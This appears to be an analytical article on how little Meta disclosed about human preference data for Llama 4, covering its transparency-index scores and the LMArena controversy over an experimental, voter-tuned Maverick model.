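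Ties like these are common when each answer either passes or fails, but they would be rare with a reward model, which might score two similar answers 1.31 and 1.27. Pass@k also requires a rule for what counts as a success. Both details suggest that Behemoth's RL relied at least partly on automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running a program. Meta says that filtering out zero-advantage prompts, together with using batches that mixed several capabilities, improved performance in mathematics, reasoning and coding, where such checks are easiest.

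But Meta also promoted Maverick as a general assistant that was good at creative writing, and no program can check whether a story is good. If the RL stage included prompts of this kind, something else had to score the answers, perhaps a reward model trained on human comparisons, like Llama 3's, or a language model acting as judge. Meta doesn't mention either, and it doesn't say whether the RL prompts included open-ended conversation.

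### Who labelled the DPO pairs

Meta says it used the final DPO stage "to handle corner cases related to model response quality", and that this stage helped balance the model's intelligence with its conversational abilities. Meta had found it hard to combine image understanding, reasoning and conversation in one model. A plausible corner case is that, after long RL training, the model solves a problem correctly but presents the solution as an unreadable block of symbols. DPO could then teach it to prefer a clear version of the same solution.

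DPO doesn't require human labels, so Meta could have created the Llama 4 pairs automatically, as it did some of Llama 3's image pairs, or used a language model's judgements, human annotators or some combination. If annotators did compare responses, they may still have rated the strength of their preferences on Llama 3's four-level scale and edited the answers they preferred, or Meta may have dropped both practices.

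The lack of any mention of human labels is weak evidence that human comparisons had become less central, because Meta had credited them prominently a year earlier. It doesn't show that Meta stopped using them. Meta's two paragraphs leave out most of the training process, including many details that must have existed, such as a learning rate.

In the announcement, Meta does mention human safety testers. It says that automated attacks freed its expert human red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, to work on newer kinds of risk. Meta also fed data from its testing back into post-training. At the end of the post, it thanks 38 partners, including the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most of the others are cloud, hardware and software companies. Meta doesn't say what any of the partners contributed, so it's unclear from the list whether Scale AI supplied labels for Llama 4.

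### The model card's sentence about vendors

Meta comes closest to describing human data for Llama 4 in the model card, which Microsoft reproduces in its AI model catalogue under the title *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Meta says it combined "human-generated data from our vendors with synthetic data to mitigate potential safety risks", and that it developed many classifiers based on language models to select high-quality prompts and responses.

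Both statements come from a passage on safety fine-tuning, and the first is explicitly about safety. The second could describe tools that Meta also used for other data, but nothing in the passage supports that reading. "Human-generated data" is also broad and could cover written prompts, example refusals or comparisons. Meta had already used the phrase "from our vendors" for safety data in its July 2024 card, so it may have reused the wording. The Llama 4 card is therefore good evidence that people outside Meta produced some of Llama 4's safety data, but it provides almost no evidence about ordinary preference comparisons.

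The card has a few other hints of human feedback. Meta says it performed "annotation" on its production infrastructure, but both people and models can annotate data. It also says it removed preachy language, corrected the use of headers, lists and tables, and made the model better at following instructions. A light DPO stage could make these kinds of changes, though Meta doesn't link them to DPO.

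Meta did disclose that it pretrained Llama 4 partly on a new source of human text, public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with its Meta AI assistant. Some of those interactions probably contain complaints such as "that's too long, try again". Pretraining teaches a model to predict such text, but doesn't by itself teach it which of two answers the user preferred.

### Llama 2, 3 and 4 compared

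Meta published a full technical report on Llama 3 three months after its April 2024 post about the model, but there is no sign that it published one for Llama 4. In its mid-2025 answers to a transparency questionnaire, Meta cited the model card and the announcement for how it built Llama 4. Chalkidis's survey of developers' documents, last updated in September 2025, also used the card as its main document for the model. A paper with a title similar to the Llama 3 report's appeared online in January 2026, but it was unofficial and has since been withdrawn.

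The table sets out what Meta disclosed about preference data for each generation.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a prompt and pick the better of two responses | The same, at every turn of a conversation | No information |
| Rating scale | Four levels, the lowest being "negligibly better / unsure" | Four levels for text, seven for images | No information |
| Edits | None mentioned | Annotators could improve the chosen response | No information |
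| Rounds | 14 weekly batches of comparisons, five rounds of tuning | Six | No information |
| Volume | 1,418,091 comparisons | Percentages only; "over 10M human-annotated examples" of unclear type for the April 2024 models | No information |
| Domain mix | Mostly helpfulness, plus safety | 82% general English, 7% code, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% multilingual | No information |
| Annotators | Four entrance tests; no numbers or backgrounds | Almost no information | Unnamed vendors, for safety data only |
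| Use in training | Reward models for rejection sampling and PPO | Reward model for rejection sampling; DPO | DPO and online RL named, but not the source of the labels or scores |
| Release of the data | No | No | No |

Meta had already disclosed less about numbers and annotators with Llama 3, but it still described the annotators' task. Outsiders don't know whether annotators had any such task for Llama 4.

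### Three questions Meta did not answer

An announcement may leave out human data simply because the company had other things to promote. A questionnaire with direct questions about human data is a better test, and Meta completed one in 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies, including Meta, prepared their own reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Meta's flagship was Llama 4. Two researchers independently scored every answer, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company saw its initial scores and could correct or add to its answers before the scores became final.

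Three of the indicators concern human data. They cover the five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions the developer gave for producing it, and the pay, location and protections of the workers. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), prints Meta's answers and scores. It lists "Not disclosed" under all three indicators, and Meta scored 0 on each. The question on workers should have been the easiest, since a company could earn the point by saying it didn't know how its data suppliers treated workers.

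A score of 0 was possible even when some information was public. Meta also scored 0 for describing its training stages, again with the answer "Not disclosed", although its announcement had named three post-training stages. The point required a clear and complete description of every stage, and Meta didn't provide even the partial description it had already published.

Meta's answer to the first question in the index is similarly incomplete. The question asks how the developer acquires data, and the options include having humans create or annotate it and using models to generate it. The scoring notes give human preference annotation as an example. Meta listed public data, licensed data and information from its own products. It left out synthetic data and human-generated data from vendors, although its own model card mentions both. The lack of any mention of annotators is therefore very weak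 evidence that nobody annotated data for Llama 4.

Meta's total score fell 29 points from the 2024 edition, to about half its earlier level. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But the other companies faced the same new indicators, and Google lost 6 points and OpenAI 14. Of the companies whose changes Wan and colleagues list, only Mistral lost more than Meta. Among the six developers in all three editions, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

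Meta earned 33% of the points for data acquisition, close to the average of 31%. Only three companies earned more than half the points, and one of them, IBM, earned every point. Wan and colleagues take this spread as evidence that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, since companies in the same industry and under similar pressures made very different decisions. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions about training data than users of a free chatbot do.

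### The same decline at other developers

Chalkidis's survey of six model families covers a longer period. Chalkidis graded the public documents on each of the survey's ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account that meets the standards of open science. No second grader checked the scores, but the survey quotes the documents at length, so readers can check many of the judgements themselves.

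For three of the six model families, GPT, Claude and Llama, the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta first published detailed accounts of human feedback and later published much less. In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had 40 contractors, described their ages, education and locations, and published their guidelines. Chalkidis found no further details about annotators in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic released its early comparisons but gave no figures for later collections. Google and Alibaba had never published much about human feedback for the other three families, Google's Gemini and Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

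Anthropic says in its Claude 3 documentation that data workers select preferred model outputs, which it uses to train its models, and Chalkidis reports a similar statement for Claude 4. Meta leaves this main question about Llama 4 open, though a similar sentence would have answered it without revealing commercial details.

In the survey's account of Llama 4, Chalkidis quotes the model card and not the announcement, and so misses the new order of training. Chalkidis also finds no information after Llama 2 about how Meta used preference data in training, though the Llama 3 report explains its use in the reward model and in DPO. Correcting this would make the change between Llama 3 and Llama 4 look sharper, because Meta had mostly stopped saying who its annotators were by 2024 but still explained how it used their labels until 2025.

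### Why Meta may have disclosed less

Meta has not explained why it wrote so little about human feedback in Llama 4. Several reasons are possible, and some have more evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation is a shift towards rewards that a program can check. Meta devotes most of its post-training account to harder prompts, RL and gains in mathematics and code, and its use of pass@k suggests automatic scoring. Chalkidis also thinks that recent reports neglect human feedback partly because developers are concentrating on reasoning, images and agents. This shift would explain why human comparisons got less space in the announcement, but not why a direct question about them was answered "Not disclosed".

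Chalkidis also suggests that developers may be replacing human judgements with AI feedback. Meta's use of Llama models to judge SFT data fits that idea, as do the classifiers mentioned in the model card. But Meta had already used Llama models to grade training data for Llama 3 while collecting six rounds of human comparisons, so using AI judges for Llama 4 doesn't rule out human comparisons. The survey's third suggestion, that developers have nothing new to report about their methods, fits Llama 4 less well. Meta said that it had "revamped" its post-training, so the role of human labels in the new version would have been something new to report.

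Commercial secrecy is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all let people download their flagship models, yet all three scored well below the most transparent companies, so a company can evidently release a model's parameters without revealing how it made them. The seven companies were preparing their answers for the index in May and June 2025, and in June Meta made a deal with Scale AI that gave it a stake in the data-labelling business. The deal may have made Meta more careful about naming suppliers, but the timing could be a coincidence, and the deal came too late to explain an announcement made in April.

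Haste could explain a short announcement, since Llama 3 also began with a blog post. It doesn't explain as well why Meta had published no technical report by the end of the year, unless the company's priorities or staff had changed in the meantime. Wan and colleagues do name Meta as a developer whose organization had changed dramatically over the previous year.

Meta also seems to have put little effort into its answers for the index. It lost the point for energy use because it had reported power in watts instead of total energy. But it had published 7.38 million hours of processor time at 700 watts, which comes to about 5,200 megawatt-hours. The index accepted estimates, so Meta could have earned the point by giving that figure and explaining how it was calculated. At least some of its zeros were therefore not due to secrecy.

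Legal caution is easier to connect with other kinds of data than with preference annotation. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Those suits mainly concern text that companies copied from books and websites, whereas annotators are paid to write prompts and compare a model's responses. Meta was clearly cautious in Europe. Its licence doesn't grant the rights to use the multimodal Llama 4 models to people living in the European Union or companies based there, and Meta didn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither decision has a known link to annotation.

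Publishing information about pay and working conditions carries a different risk, which is press scrutiny. Since 2023, journalists have reported on companies that outsource this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. Chalkidis calls the silence about these workers "labor obfuscation" because it hides how much the models depend on human labour. A company might well prefer to avoid that scrutiny, but this would be a reason for withholding details about the workers, not for withholding the fact that they compared responses.

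The shift in training methods probably explains much of what Meta chose to write about in April. Secrecy and lack of effort are both more likely than that shift to explain why the three questions went unanswered, but the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

### What came after Llama 4

Meta's next major models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs and belong to a different family. Meta announced the first of them in *Introducing Muse Spark* in April 2026. Even a full account of how Meta trained these models would not reveal how it trained Llama 4.

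Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says that the company made the September model easier to use by applying what it had learned from months of adoption of its coding tool and its service for developers. Users' experience therefore influenced the model, but this could have happened in different ways. Meta could have trained on users' ratings or conversations, or its staff could have read complaints and fixed the most common faults.

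A month later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced Meta's return to releasing a leading model's parameters. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Outside researchers can run such a model and test which kinds of answer it favours, but they can't tell from its parameters who, if anyone, compared the responses that shaped those preferences.

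Some of Meta's researchers continued to work with human feedback. The AdvancedIF project, for example, used expert-based checklists, but it started from the finished Maverick model, so it doesn't supply the details missing from the April account.

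## The Llama 4 version tuned for human voters

Meta's Llama 4 announcement included one result based on human judgements. Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and took the name Arena in January 2026.

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Each vote is a preference comparison, but the process differs greatly from Llama 3's annotation, for which Meta paid annotators, reviewed their work and gave them feedback. LMArena's voters are volunteers who need not check whether an answer is true. They also ask whatever they like, whereas Meta fixed the mix of prompts in its own human evaluation of Llama 3.

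LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the basic reward model loss. Here the hidden strength belongs to a whole model instead of a single response. If models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the expected share of wins for A, leaving out ties, is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time, and a lead of 200 points about 76%.

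### From second place to 32nd

The experimental version, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, entered the ranking in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that this version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. But Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that got it.

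LMArena said in a statement within days that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to rank the downloadable version as well, and said it was updating its policies. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena".

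*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April, a week after the release. It also pointed out that many models' scores differed only marginally, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A difference in rank does not correspond to a fixed number of points, so a model can rank much lower with only a slightly lower score. If the released model was 100 points behind the experimental one, voters would be expected to prefer the experimental one 64% of the time, or 70% of the time if the gap was 150 points.

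### What the voters rewarded

In the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the downloadable version lacked this expressive style. The experimental version's style was a sharp change from Llama 3, for which Meta had filtered excessive emojis and exclamation points out of the training data.

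The battles show that the model wrote this way and often won, but not that it won because of its style. LMArena has a method for estimating the effect, called style control. It adds measurable features of the two answers, such as length and number of headings, to the statistical model of the votes. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

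Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_A$ and $z_B$ describe the style of their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each feature of style affects the vote. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against an equally good one only because it writes longer answers. Without the adjustment, it would be rated about 70 points higher. The adjustment attributes the extra wins to length, provided that length has a similar effect in the site's other battles.

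With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. Its score fell 110 points to 1307, but that drop doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the adjustment can change every other model's score too. The change in rank is easier to interpret, and suggests that style helped the model noticeably but that voters would have ranked it highly anyway.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from the same month, extended the method to emojis and tone. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. These are the estimated effects on the vote:

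| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | +0.238 |
| Headings | +0.029 |
| Lists | +0.020 |
| Bold text | +0.014 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | +0.029 |
| Positive tone | +0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Emojis, which critics of Maverick had mocked, had almost no effect once the analysis accounted for length, formatting and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena thinks the second result may reflect requests such as "Roast me". The experimental Maverick again dropped in rank when the analysis controlled for all these features.

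LMArena cautions that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. The same problem affects length. If a longer answer wins because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, style control may attribute part of that advantage to style.

Voters' preference for a lively style had helped an earlier Llama model. *VibeCheck* (2024) examined battles between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and two models that beat it on traditional benchmarks, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was more humorous, used more formatting and commented much less on ethics, and all three traits were associated with winning votes. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, did not benefit from its style. According to Arena, it rose substantially in the rankings when LMArena first controlled for length and formatting in August 2024.

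Surge AI criticizes the voters more harshly. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, in some cases because the winning answer contained invented facts. Surge AI sells paid annotation, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes, and it checked the votes only against its own judgement. Its examples still show a real weakness, because a visitor who doesn't know the right answer may well choose the more impressive one. In 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

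### What Meta could have tuned it with

A model can be optimized for human preference in more than one way. As with Llama 4's final DPO stage, the labels could have come from people, a model or both, and neither Meta nor LMArena has said which.

Meta could also have learned from LMArena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that a developer who serves a model to the site through its own system can collect every prompt visitors send to that model. Under LMArena's policy, developers whose models run on another company's system could ask for 20% of the data from their models' battles, including the votes.

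Such data can be useful for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of LMArena data in an SFT mix from 0% to 70% lifted a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rightly objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a gain among human voters. The experiment shows what a developer could do with the data, but there is no evidence that Meta did it.

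The episode therefore shows that Meta tuned one version of Maverick for human preference, but not that it used new human comparisons to do so. It shows even less about the downloadable model. The two versions may have shared most of their training, including the light DPO stage Meta described in its announcement, and differed only at the end. Their differences in style and rank are good evidence that whatever made the experimental version so popular was missing or much weaker in the released one.

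### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta could also find a version that voters liked by entering many and seeing which did best. LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in March 2025 alone, just before the Llama 4 release. Google had the second most, with 10 between January and March. Meta's total rises to 43 when LMArena's separate ranking for images is included.

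The full study drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers, but the count of private models came from about 5,800 battles that the team collected itself. That set includes the models' answers about their own identity, which are not always reliable. The team considers its count conservative because it covers only three months and only some of LMArena's rankings. LMArena has confirmed that it helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, and it did not dispute the number 27 in its point-by-point response to the study.

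Eight of the study's 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on LMArena. They disclose this and say the project grew out of their experience submitting models to the site.

Testing many variants can raise the best score through luck, because a score from a few thousand votes is partly random, and through real variation, because some variants appeal to voters more than others. Singh and colleagues simulated both effects together, but their paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed.

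LMArena simulated tests of identical models, which isolates luck, and found a gain of only about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, and the highest of 27 scores would on average be about twice that far above the mean. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical, luck would have added around 13 points to the best one, enough to raise its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%.

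Meta's variants presumably weren't identical. If their true appeal to voters had typically differed by 25 points, picking the best would have gained about 50. Singh and colleagues tested both identical and different variants on the real site, using Cohere's models. Two copies of the same model scored 1052 and 1069, well within the margin of error, though four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their margins of error also overlap, so neither test shows how large the advantage of picking the best variant is.

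LMArena argues that the second kind of gain is not a distortion, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence works when the developer releases the winning model, but the Llama 4 model that the public could download was not the one with the high score. LMArena also says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's place in the ranking.

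Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the private variants scored, so the experimental version may not have been the best of them, or even one of the 27. It could have been one, since the date in its name, 26 March, falls in the month when the researchers saw the variants. Willison objected that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time.

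LMArena denied favouring large companies, on the grounds that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity. Private testing was common by then, and LMArena had carried out more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models by April 2025, according to Arena (2025). In September 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has enough new votes, which reduces the effect of luck on its score, but the scores of withdrawn variants remain secret.

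### The accusation about test questions

A separate rumour spread during the same days that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the fixed questions that benchmarks use to measure a finished model. A model trained on those questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers. LMArena has no fixed test set because visitors write their own prompts, so a model could top its ranking without having trained on test questions. Proof that Meta tuned a model for voters is therefore not evidence for the rumour.

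Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, called the accusation "simply not true" and said "we would never do that", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He blamed the uneven quality users had noticed on cloud services still adjusting their software to the new models. Such details can affect test scores. When the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder. But faulty software wouldn't explain the experimental version, which Meta acknowledged was a different model.

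In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This fits what happened on LMArena and suggests that the practice went beyond one ranking, though LeCun's quoted remarks don't name the other benchmarks or accuse anyone of training on test questions. He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun may not have witnessed these events directly, since he had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.
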